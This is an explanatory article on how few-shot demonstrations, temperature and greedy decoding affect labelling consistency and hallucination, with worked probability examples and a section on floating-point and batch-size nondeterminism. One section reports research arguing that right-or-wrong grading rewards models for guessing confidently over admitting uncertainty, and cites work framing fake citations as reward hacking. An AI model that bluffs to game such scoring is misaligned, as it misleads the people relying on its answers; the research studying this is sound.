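# Effects of few-shot prompting and deterministic decoding on consistency and hallucination in language models

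## Few-shot prompts, greedy decoding, consistency and hallucination explained

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. People use such models to sort customer reviews, code interview transcripts, tag medical notes and answer factual questions in bulk. Many of them combine few-shot prompting with deterministic decoding, hoping for stable, accurate output. Few-shot prompting places several worked examples, or demonstrations, in the prompt before the item to be answered. Deterministic decoding selects the model's top-scoring continuation at every step instead of drawing one at random, and users normally request it by setting a number called the temperature to zero.

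Demonstrations change the scores that the model computes, while the temperature changes only how the software picks from those scores. A small labelling task shows the difference.

A restaurant owner wants a model to label each customer review positive, negative or mixed, and give a one-sentence reason. One review reads, "The food was excellent, but we waited an hour for our table." The owner considers "mixed" the correct label.

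### From scores to words

The model generates its answer one token at a time. A token may be a whole word or part of one. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software selects one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so early choices affect everything after them. For example, if the answer opens with "negative", the model generates its reason from text that already contains that word.

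A function called the softmax turns logits into probabilities. For a token $i$ with logit $z_i$ and a temperature $T$,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where the sum runs over all tokens under consideration. Suppose that the model, after reading the review, gives "negative" a logit of 2, "mixed" a logit of 1 and "positive" a logit of 0, and that every other token scores too low to matter. (The numbers are invented for the arithmetic.) At a temperature of 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 the division doubles the logits to 4, 2 and 0. The exponentials become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, with a sum of 62.99.

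| Label | Logit | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 | Share of greedy answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| negative | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| mixed | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| positive | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits, divided by the temperature: $p_i/p_j = e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. Halving the temperature squares that ratio, so "negative" goes from 2.72 times as probable as "mixed" to 7.39 times. As the temperature approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100%, but the order of the tokens stays the same. The formula is undefined at exactly zero, so software normally skips the random draw and takes the top token.

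Sampling means making that random draw. At a temperature of 1, the owner who submits the same review 100 times should expect about 67 answers of "negative", 24 of "mixed" and 9 of "positive". Software can also trim the list of candidates before it draws. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p$ at 0.9 and the temperature at 1, "positive" drops out because "negative" and "mixed" together reach 91%. Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models* that trimming is useful because a draw from the long tail of improbable tokens can make the text incoherent.

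Greedy decoding always takes the highest-scoring token. In the example, it returns the wrong label, "negative", every time. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would return the correct label, "mixed", in about one run out of four. If "mixed" had the highest logit, greedy decoding would be right every time. Greedy decoding removes random variation, and whether that helps depends on which label the model ranks first.

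When the output includes a written reason and not just a one-token label, choosing the most likely token at each step may not produce the most likely sentence. Xiao and Zhu note that greedy decoding can discard a good sequence early on. Suppose the reason can begin with "The" (60%) or "Customer" (40%), and the most likely way to finish the sentence has a probability of 50% after "The" but 90% after "Customer". Greedy decoding starts with "The", so the full sentence has a probability of at most 30%, while starting with "Customer" could have produced one with a probability of 36%.

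### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and no demonstrations:

```
Label the review positive, negative or mixed, then give
a one-sentence reason.

Review: The food was excellent, but we waited an hour for our table.
Label:
```

The few-shot version of the same prompt adds solved cases:

```
Label the review positive, negative or mixed, then give
a one-sentence reason.

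Review: Friendly staff and the best soup in town.
Label: positive
Reason: The customer praises the staff and the soup.

Review: Cold fries, and nobody apologised.
Label: negative
Reason: The customer complains about the food and the service.

Review: Lovely terrace, but they got our bill wrong twice.
Label: mixed
Reason: The customer likes the terrace but complains about the bill.

Review: The food was excellent, but we waited an hour for our table.
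Label:
```

The demonstrations show that one compliment plus one complaint counts as "mixed" and that the label is a single lower-case word, neither of which the instruction specified. They change the text from which the model computes its logits, but not its weights, the numbers fixed by training. This may move "mixed" from second place to first, but it may also fail to do so, or shift another review towards the wrong label. Xiao and Zhu warn that even reordering the sentences of a prompt can change what a model returns.

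Demonstrations also have a practical use in showing the model what output format to follow. In one of the textbook's examples, a zero-shot prompt asks for the polarity of a complaint about slow restaurant service, and the model correctly classifies the text as negative, but in a full sentence. A program that expects only a label must then extract it from the sentence, a step Xiao and Zhu call label mapping. Alternatively, the program can compare the probabilities of only the permitted label words and choose the most probable one.

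Few-shot prompting became widely known through GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI presented in 2020. Until then, developers had usually fitted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) kept the weights fixed and put typically 10 to 100 demonstrations in the prompt, about as many as GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens allowed. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. Few-shot results stayed poor on some other tests, including ANLI, in which the model must judge whether one statement follows from another. Brown and colleagues also did not settle whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one from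 its training.

GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, and demonstrations were often the clearest way to specify a task. Developers have since trained their models to follow plain instructions, so the size of GPT-3's gain is a poor guide to how much demonstrations help now.

### Why people add a temperature of zero

Labelling calls for one answer per item, so random variation has no obvious use. Someone who has written good demonstrations may reasonably feel that the prompt now defines the task and that sampling can only add noise. Xiao and Zhu recommend deterministic methods where varying outputs could cause confusion, and state that such methods always return the same output for the same input. This is true mathematically, and many users expect it in practice, but Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, found that hosted models at temperature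 zero do not always return the same output for the same input.

Several recent commercial models no longer let developers set the temperature. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* acknowledged in November 2025 that earlier models had often benefited from tuning it, but strongly recommended leaving it at 1.0 for Gemini 3 because lower values might cause looping or worse performance. For Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Google's interface ignores the temperature altogether, and future models will return an error if a request includes it. Google advises developers who want more determinism to write explicit rules into the system instruction, which applies to all of a model's answers. *What's new in Gemini 3.8 Flash*, also from Google, still tells developers to delete the parameter.

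Other companies' models have also stopped letting users set the temperature. OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists the temperature as unsupported and ignored for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, developers quote an error message that rejects the parameter. If a service ignores the setting without returning an error, a user can request a temperature of zero and wrongly believe that the model is decoding greedily. Findings about greedy decoding therefore apply most directly to older hosted models and to models that people run on their own machines, where they control the decoding.

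### Four properties that "consistent" can refer to

When the restaurant owner says the labels should be consistent, "consistent" could mean several things, and a model can be consistent in one sense but not the others.

| Property | What it compares | A case in which it holds while another fails |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run consistency | Answers to an identical prompt | All ten runs return "negative" for the review about the long wait, so accuracy fails. |
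| Stability under changed prompts | Answers to different prompts for the same task | Five sets of demonstrations all yield "mixed", yet every reason mentions only the wait, so label and rationale disagree. |
| Accuracy | Labels and the correct answers | The model gets 80 of 100 reviews right with either order of the demonstrations, but errs on different reviews each time, so stability under changed prompts fails. |
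| Agreement between label and rationale | The label and the written reason beside it | One run returns "mixed" and cites the food and the wait, the next returns "negative" and cites only the wait, so run-to-run consistency fails. |

Temperature most directly affects run-to-run consistency. It does not change which label ranks first, so a model using greedy decoding can give the same answer to one prompt a thousand times, then switch when someone swaps two demonstrations. Researchers call such changes prompt sensitivity. A fair test of it also needs repeated runs of each prompt, because otherwise ordinary variation between runs can be mistaken for an effect of the new wording.

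Accuracy can stay the same while individual labels change. In the table's third case, the model makes 20 errors under each order of the demonstrations. If no review appears in both sets of errors, 40 of the 100 labels have changed while accuracy has stayed at 80%. An owner who wants only the overall share of unhappy customers might tolerate that, but one who sends an apology to every customer with a "negative" label could not. Repeating an answer is not evidence that it is correct, so Atil and colleagues count agreement between runs whether or not the shared answer is right.

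Checking whether a label and its rationale agree tests only the written answer. A rationale can fit its label perfectly and still leave out what determined the label. Whether the rationale reflects what determined the label is a separate property, which researchers call faithfulness.

### Two kinds of hallucination

A model hallucinates when it states as fact something that is false or that the supplied text does not support. A checker needs only the supplied text to find an unsupported statement, but needs knowledge of the world to find a false one.

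Suppose the model explains its label for the review about the long wait with "The customer found the prices too high". The review never mentions prices, so it does not support this reason, although the customer may well have thought so. Suppose another review reads "Best pizza in Naples, the capital of Italy", and the model gives the reason "The customer loved the pizza in Naples, Italy's capital". The review fully supports this reason, but the reason is wrong about the capital, which is Rome. Comparing each reason with its review would catch only the unsupported claim about prices. Checking the reasons against an encyclopaedia would catch the error about Naples, but could not show whether the customer found the prices too high.

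*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) traces how "hallucination" first referred to output not grounded in the input and then, as models grew more capable, came to include output that is wrong about the world. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a survey, adds a category for logical fallacies, which would fit a reason such as "The food was excellent, so the customer had no complaints." The survey uses "faithfulness" to mean fidelity to a source, whereas research on rationales uses it to mean fidelity to whatever produced the answer.

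Researchers have not settled on a single working definition of hallucination, as *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) observes. The paper defines it broadly, as any statement without qualifying language that a competent human expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. Under this definition, a true statement counts as a hallucination if the expert cannot confirm it. Two studies using different definitions could correctly score the same answers and report quite different hallucination rates, so a rate means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

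Labelling the review about the long wait "negative" is a classification error, which labelling studies generally count under accuracy rather than hallucination. Hallucination can occur in the reason the model gives for its label. If the model writes "negative" and then explains that the customer loved the food but disliked the wait, it has not hallucinated, because the review supports both claims, even though they fit a different label.

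## What probability theory predicts about the two settings

Some effects of greedy decoding and of demonstrations can be worked out with arithmetic, without running a model. The simplest case is a single-token answer.

Suppose the restaurant owner has improved the prompt, and for the review about the long wait the model now gives "negative" a probability of 45%, "mixed" 40% and "positive" 15%. The correct answer is still "mixed". Sampling at a temperature of 1 returns it in 40% of runs, and two sampled runs agree with each other only 38.5% of the time (0.45² + 0.40² + 0.15²). Greedy decoding returns "negative" in every run, so it is consistent but always wrong. In general, sampling returns the correct answer with the probability $p$ that the model gives it, while greedy decoding returns it in every run if it is the most probable answer and in no runs otherwise.

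For choosing a single label, greedy decoding is still at least as accurate on average as sampling if the model is calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that labels given 45% are correct 45% of the time. Over many reviews with the split above, greedy decoding on a calibrated model would be right 45% of the time and sampling 38.5%. With label probabilities $p_i$, sampling has an expected accuracy of $\sum_i p_i^2$, which cannot exceed the largest $p_i$, the expected accuracy of greedy decoding.

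Under greedy decoding, a demonstration changes the answer only if it changes which label is most probable. In the same example, the logit of "negative" exceeds that of "mixed" by only ln(0.45/0.40), or about 0.12. A demonstration that raised the logit of "mixed" by slightly more than that would take greedy decoding from always wrong to always right on this review, while sampling would go from 40% to about 43% correct. If the gap had been 1, as it was under the owner's earlier prompt, the same demonstration would not have changed the greedy answer.

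### When the reason comes before the label

Many prompts ask for the reason before the label. With these prompts, greedy decoding can miss the most probable label, just as it can miss the most probable sentence.

Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to opening its reason with "Because" and 40% to opening it with "Given". After "Because", it gives label A 45% and label B 55%. After "Given", it gives A 90% and B 10%.

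| First word | Label | Probability of the whole output |
|---|---|---|
| Because | A | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 |
| Because | B | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 |
| Given | A | 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.36 |
| Given | B | 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 |

Label A has a total probability of 0.63, but greedy decoding always picks "Because" and then B. If A is correct, a single random sample has a 63% chance of being right, while greedy decoding is always wrong.

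Lowering the temperature changes which label is most likely in this example, which never happens with a one-token answer. The chance of ending on A falls from 63% to 58% at a temperature of 0.5, and to 35% at 0.2, where the model opens with "Because" in almost nine runs out of ten. The owner's prompt avoids this problem by asking for the label first, although a reason written afterwards cannot influence the label.

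### Voting over samples

One remedy is to sample many outputs, ignore the reasons and count the labels. Each label's share of the samples estimates its total probability over all the reasons that lead to it. In the example, a single sample returns A 63% of the time, and a majority vote over five samples returns A 73% of the time. With forty samples, A wins outright about 94% of the time.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, named this method self-consistency. They used chain-of-thought prompts, whose demonstrations spell out the reasoning before each answer, and chose the answer

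$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$$

where $a_i$ is the answer at the end of the $i$-th sampled output and $m$ is the number of samples. With Google's PaLM-540B, a temperature of 0.7 and 40 samples per question, accuracy on the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K rose from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it rose only from 79.0% to 80.7%. The greedy runs used the same demonstrations, so the gains came from sampling and voting alone. Models have changed a great deal since 2022, and the size of the gains may not carry over.

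Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability of its output. On GSM8K this scored 74.1%, no better than counting every vote equally, because the model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions. A chain of reasoning's high probability was therefore weak evidence that its answer was correct, which is a problem for a method that follows a single high-probability chain.

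Voting cannot correct the label for the review with the 45–40 split, because "negative" wins more reliably as the owner takes more samples. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, but this holds only for questions on which the correct answer has the largest total probability. The guide adds that a correct answer with a probability of just 30% can still win if the wrong answers are spread across many alternatives. That helps with arithmetic, where there are countless wrong numbers, but much less with labels. If the correct label out of three has 30%, the other two share 70%, so at least one of them has 35% or more.

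Wang and colleagues note that the method needs a fixed set of possible answers. Applying it to free text requires a way to decide whether two outputs agree. Semantic entropy, which is used to detect hallucination, addresses this problem by measuring how far sampled answers differ in meaning.

### Facts the training data cannot settle

Greedy decoding and voting both use the model's probabilities to choose an output. No such method can recover a fact that the model could not have learned from its training data. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) formalized this as a lower bound on how often a calibrated model hallucinates.

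The bound concerns arbitrary facts that nobody can deduce from other facts, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. Sums are different, since a model can learn the rule. Suppose a fifth of the lunch reports in the training data appear exactly once. According to a statistical result that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of items seen only once estimates the chance that the next item will be new, so about a fifth of future lunch reports will be absent from the training data. A calibrated model must devote about a fifth of its output to unseen lunches, but it cannot tell the true ones from the false ones. Since false ones are far more numerous, nearly all of that fifth will be false.

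In their simplest version, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \geq \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by $n$, the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training data are large and false statements vastly outnumber true ones.

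Several assumptions make the task easier than it is in practice. The training data contain no errors, each document states at most one such fact, and the world never changes. The result depends more on a regularity condition, which in its simplest form makes every unseen statement equally likely to be true. The model also writes without a prompt, whereas a model labeling reviews is given one. Kalai and Vempala state that they have not shown hallucination to be inevitable. Their bound also gives no statistical reason for a model to invent references to published papers, since most papers are mentioned many times.

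Later work has narrowed the bound's practical use. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that hallucination must exist from the claim about its rate, and shows that a version of the bound with weaker assumptions becomes uninformative once the training corpus is large enough. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tried to fit precise coefficients to the relationship, but found that they varied widely with the model and the data, and kept only the qualitative pattern. Counting the facts that appear once in a corpus therefore shouldn't be expected to give a model's hallucination rate.

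Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They related producing an answer to judging one. Take an even mix of valid answers and random wrong ones, and let the model act as judge by accepting every answer to which it gives more than a certain probability. Then

$$\text{err} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} - \delta$$

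where $\text{err}$ is the share of sampled answers that are wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the mix that the model misjudges ("iiv" abbreviates "Is it valid?"), and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. $V_c$ and $E_c$ are the valid and the wrong answers to prompt $c$. For a birthday, the fraction is 2/364, because the right date and "I don't know" are valid and the other 364 dates are wrong. A judge that did no better than chance would misjudge half the mix, which pushes the bound on wrong answers close to 100%.

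For arbitrary facts, this gives a bound similar to the earlier one. If a fifth of the birthday examples in the training data are each the only mention of that person's birthday, a base model (one trained only to predict text) should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the correction terms in the theorem lower that figure by about one percentage point, before any allowance for miscalibration.

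### What these bounds mean for greedy decoding

Both results apply to errors in text sampled from the model's own distribution. Greedy decoding replaces that distribution with one that puts all the probability on a single answer. The new distribution is usually badly miscalibrated, and subtracting the miscalibration term can reduce the lower bound on errors to zero or less. Greedy decoding could therefore reduce errors, but only if abstaining is the model's most probable response.

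Suppose a model has never seen a certain person's birthday, and it assigns 30% probability to "I don't know" and spreads the other 70% evenly over 365 dates. Sampling names a date in 70% of runs, and the date is almost always wrong. If the answers are bare dates such as "March 7", greedy decoding always returns "I don't know", because no month has a probability near 30%. But if every dated answer opens with "The birthday is", that opening has 70% probability, so greedy decoding chooses it and must then pick a date, which has one chance in 365 of being right. The wording of the answers alone therefore determines whether greedy decoding never hallucinates or almost always does.

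Labelling with no option to abstain offers no such escape. Kalai and colleagues prove a version for multiple-choice questions with exactly one correct answer out of $C$, and it has no miscalibration term:

$$\text{err} \geq 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{opt}$$

where $\text{opt}$ is the lowest rate at which any model of the given type misjudges answers in the even mix. A greedy labeller with three labels shows how the factor arises. If it mislabels 20% of reviews, it rejects the correct label for those 20%. It also accepts a random wrong label 10% of the time, because on half of the reviews it gets wrong, the random label happens to match its own. Averaged over the mix, it misjudges 15%, and 4/3 of 15% is 20%. Making such a labeller more accurate takes a model, or a prompt, that separates right labels from wrong ones better.

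### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Training after the base stage could teach a model to abstain, and Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because of how developers test models.

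Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $q$ of being right then earns $q$ points on average, so any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining. Of the ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded this way, and the tenth gave abstentions only partial credit. They propose stating a confidence target $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. The expected score of a guess becomes

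$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $q$ exceeds $t$. With a target of 0.5, an error costs one point. A calibrated model that gives its top label 45% would then lose 0.10 points on average by answering and should abstain, whereas right-or-wrong grading would pay it 0.45 points for the same guess. A researcher who picks a labelling prompt by accuracy alone, with no credit for "unclear", creates the same incentive.

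The proof assumes that a test-taker maximises its score. It does not show how much of any particular model's hallucination comes from this incentive and how much from lacking the fact. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) identifies this gap and tries to fill it by experiment. *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

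### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

Demonstrations change the probabilities themselves. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, account for this by treating demonstrations as evidence about which task the user means. In their theory, each training document comes from a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that governs which words follow which. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. Given a prompt, it does the same, and its prediction averages over the concepts $\theta$ that could have produced the prompt:

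$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(y \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\, p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta$$

The restaurant prompt illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose the owner's instruction has two possible readings. Under the "balance" reading, a review with praise and a complaint has a 90% probability of being "mixed". Under the "verdict" reading, the complaint usually decides the label, so such a review has a 20% probability of being "mixed" and is otherwise "negative". If the model initially assigns 30% probability to the balance reading and 70% to the verdict reading, the probability of "mixed" for the review about the long wait is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%, and greedy decoding returns "negative".

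The owner now adds the demonstration about the lovely terrace and the wrong bill, labelled "mixed". That label is 4.5 times as probable under the balance reading, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of that reading from 30% to 66%. The probability of "mixed" for the new review is also 66%, so the greedy answer changes to "mixed". A second demonstration of the same kind would raise the probability of "mixed" to 83%. The demonstrations about the good soup and the cold fries fit both readings equally well, so they may help with the format but give no evidence about how to label a review that contains both praise and a complaint.

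Xie and colleagues prove that, as the number of demonstrations grows without limit, the top-ranked answer becomes the best one available for the intended task. The proof offers no guarantee for a prompt with three demonstrations. It requires each demonstration to carry enough information distinguishing the intended concept from every other to outweigh the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together, which ordinary documents seldom do. It also assumes that the model fits its training distribution exactly, that a hidden Markov model (a kind of random process) generated the text, and that the intended concept was among those in training.

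In their simulations, small models trained on artificial text built from five concepts did not fully match the ideal. Accuracy rose with more and longer demonstrations, but reordering the same four demonstrations changed it by 10 to 40%, whereas the multiplication in the restaurant example gives the same result in any order. The models failed on concepts absent from their training data. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, perhaps because the prompt's unfamiliar layout hurt more than the few demonstrations helped.

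*A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) says the Bayesian account leaves open how a model acquires its concepts in training and how demonstrations pick out the relevant one. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) starts from the same artificial setting but compares the prediction to an average of the demonstrated answers, weighted by how similar each example is to the new item. On that view, the owner's choice of reviews matters as well as the accuracy of their labels.

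### How a correct demonstration can mislead

If demonstrations are evidence, a correct one can be evidence for the wrong rule. For example, every "mixed" review in the owner's prompt might contain the word "but", while no other demonstration does. The labels would all be correct, yet they would fit the rule that any review containing "but" is "mixed" just as well as they would fit the intended rule. A model that gives more weight to the "but" rule will mislabel "We had never tried Thai food, but we loved every dish."

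Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, call this kind of failure contextual evidence shift. They consider ordinary demonstrations and altered ones, such as film reviews rewritten with a negation and relabelled correctly. If a share $\rho$ of the demonstrations is altered, the prompt presents the model with a mixture of evidence,

$$P_\rho = (1-\rho)\,P_0 + \rho\,P_1$$

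where $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the distributions of ordinary and altered examples. Both obey the same labelling rule, but the mixture can still shift what the model infers about which features matter. A demonstration is correct if its label follows the rule. It is useful if removing it would raise the error rate on the items the user cares about, and harmful if removing it would lower that rate.

A model need not weigh all demonstrations equally, so Qiu and colleagues replace $\rho$ with an effective share $m$, the total weight $w_i$ that falls on altered demonstrations. Suppose two of four demonstrations are altered, so that $\rho$ is 0.5, and the one nearest the new item has a weight of 0.4 while the other three have 0.2 each. Then $m$ is 0.6. Removing demonstration $i$, if it is an altered one, changes the effective share to

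$$m_{-i} = \frac{m - w_i}{1 - w_i}$$

which for the heavily weighted one gives 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33. If the error rate on ordinary items rises by 3 percentage points for every 10-point rise in $m$, deleting this one correct demonstration lowers the error rate by 8 points. On items that resemble the altered examples the slope may run the other way, and the same demonstration would then help.

The effect can be large. In their tests with greedy decoding, Llama-2-7B labelled 100.0% of film reviews correctly with ordinary demonstrations, 96.4% with none and 56.9% when all the demonstrations were altered. The formula would not have predicted those figures, because its weights are an abstract measure of influence that nobody can extract from the model. Only an experiment can establish whether errors rise or fall with $m$. Qiu and colleagues call the framework an "explanatory abstraction". An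 owner can use it before running the prompt to look for accidental patterns like the shared "but", though not to calculate which correct demonstration will do harm.

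## Why the same request can give different answers at temperature zero

The calculations so far assumed that a model computes the same logits every time it processes the same prompt. On a busy server, the logits often differ slightly from run to run, and greedy decoding can turn a slight difference into a different answer. This is a likely reason Atil and colleagues saw hosted models' outputs vary at temperature zero, although outsiders cannot inspect a company's servers to confirm it.

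### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits and round after every step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004, 0.004 and 0.004. Working from left to right, it computes 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004 and rounds to 1.00. The next two additions round the same way, so the total is 1.00. If the machine adds the numbers in pairs instead, it gets 1.00 from the first pair and 0.008 from the second, and their sum, 1.008, rounds to 1.01.

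Ordinary addition is associative, which means that grouping does not affect the total. Floating-point addition, the rounded kind that computers perform, is not:

$$(a + b) + c \neq a + (b + c) \quad \text{for some } a, b, c$$

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true total of zero. Computing a logit involves a great many such sums.

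The size of the error depends on the number format. FP32 stores 23 binary digits after the leading one, FP16 stores 10, and BF16, which is often used to run language models, stores only 7. The gaps between neighbouring numbers also widen as the numbers grow. Between 16 and 32, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, while FP16 can represent multiples of about 0.016. In the restaurant example, after the owner improved the prompt, the logit of "negative" exceeded that of "mixed" by 0.12, less than one BF16 step in that range.

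### The order depends on other people's requests

A server keeps its graphics processor (GPU) busy by handling many users' requests together, as a batch. A kernel is the program for a single GPU operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Many kernels divide their work differently depending on the batch size.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with a request that needs the sum of four numbers. When the request is alone, the kernel splits the sum between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. When three other requests share the batch, each unit can take whole requests, so one unit adds $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ from left to right. With the four numbers above, the request gets 1.01 when it is alone and 1.00 when it shares the batch. The other requests affect only how the kernel divides the work.

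A kernel is batch-invariant if a request gets the same result in every batch. Zhao and colleagues write this as

$$x_i = x'_j \implies F_n(X)_i = F_m(X')_j$$

where $F_n$ is the kernel applied to a batch $X$ of $n$ requests and $F_m$ is the same kernel applied to a batch $X'$ of $m$ requests. Identical inputs must give identical outputs, whatever the batch sizes and wherever the request sits in each batch. Many standard kernels fail this condition. The restaurant owner has no control over how many other people are using the server, so from the owner's side the batch size, and with it the rounding, varies unpredictably.

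### From a rounding error to a different word

Most rounding errors have no effect on a greedy answer, because the top token stays on top. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for a change. Let $v_1$ be the top token in one run, $z(v)$ the logit of token $v$ in that run, and $\Delta z(v)$ the amount by which that logit differs in another run. Leaving exact ties aside, the second run picks a different token if and only if some token $v$ satisfies

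$$\Delta z(v) - \Delta z(v_1) > z(v_1) - z(v)$$

Rounding changes the top token only if another token gains more on it than the gap between their logits, so only close gaps are at risk. If rounding lowers the logit of "negative" by 0.07 and raises that of "mixed" by 0.06, "mixed" gains 0.13 and overtakes "negative" if the gap was smaller than that. Those would be fairly large errors. When Du and colleagues switched a small model from one 16-bit format to the other, a typical logit moved by about 0.026.

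*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a case in which changing the configuration changed the model's next word. Under one configuration, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, so greedy decoding chose "know". Under another, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so it chose "have". The first pair of probabilities implies a logit gap of 0.125, which is exactly one BF16 step for logits between 16 and 32, so a one-step shift could have made the two words equally likely.

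Once one token differs between two runs, the model generates every later token from a different text. The restaurant owner's prompt asks for the label first, so only a near-tie at the start of the answer can change the label. If the model reasoned for 500 tokens before giving its label, a near-tie at any of those tokens could also change it.

### One prompt, a thousand times

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 distinct texts. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random had at most about an 8% chance of matching word for word.

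All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 account for at most 8 of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split later into at least 72 different texts.

The researchers then replaced the kernels for the three operations that involve long sums (normalization, matrix multiplication and attention) with batch-invariant versions. All 1,000 texts came out identical, which is strong evidence that the batch-dependent kernels caused the variation. However, the experiment used only one prompt and one model, so the 80 texts do not give a rate that applies to other prompts or models.

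A smaller test shows how unstable such counts are. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran one prompt alone and in four kinds of batch on Qwen3-8B. In a batch of eight identical prompts, the output first differed from that of the lone run at token 58, but in the larger batches it matched. When Verma repeated the comparison five times, every output was the same. Repeated tests of gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model that routes each token through only some of its components, gave 3.8 distinct texts on average. Batch size can therefore change a greedy answer, but how often depends on the prompt and the model.

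### How much test scores move

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by running four models with greedy decoding under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. They repeated each run in BF16, FP16 and FP32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on two mathematics tests.

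| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24 amounts to fewer than three problems, because the benchmark has only 30 problems, each worth 3.33 points. On the larger MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about one point. The small size of AIME'24 may also explain why one reasoning model varied more in FP16 than in the less precise BF16.

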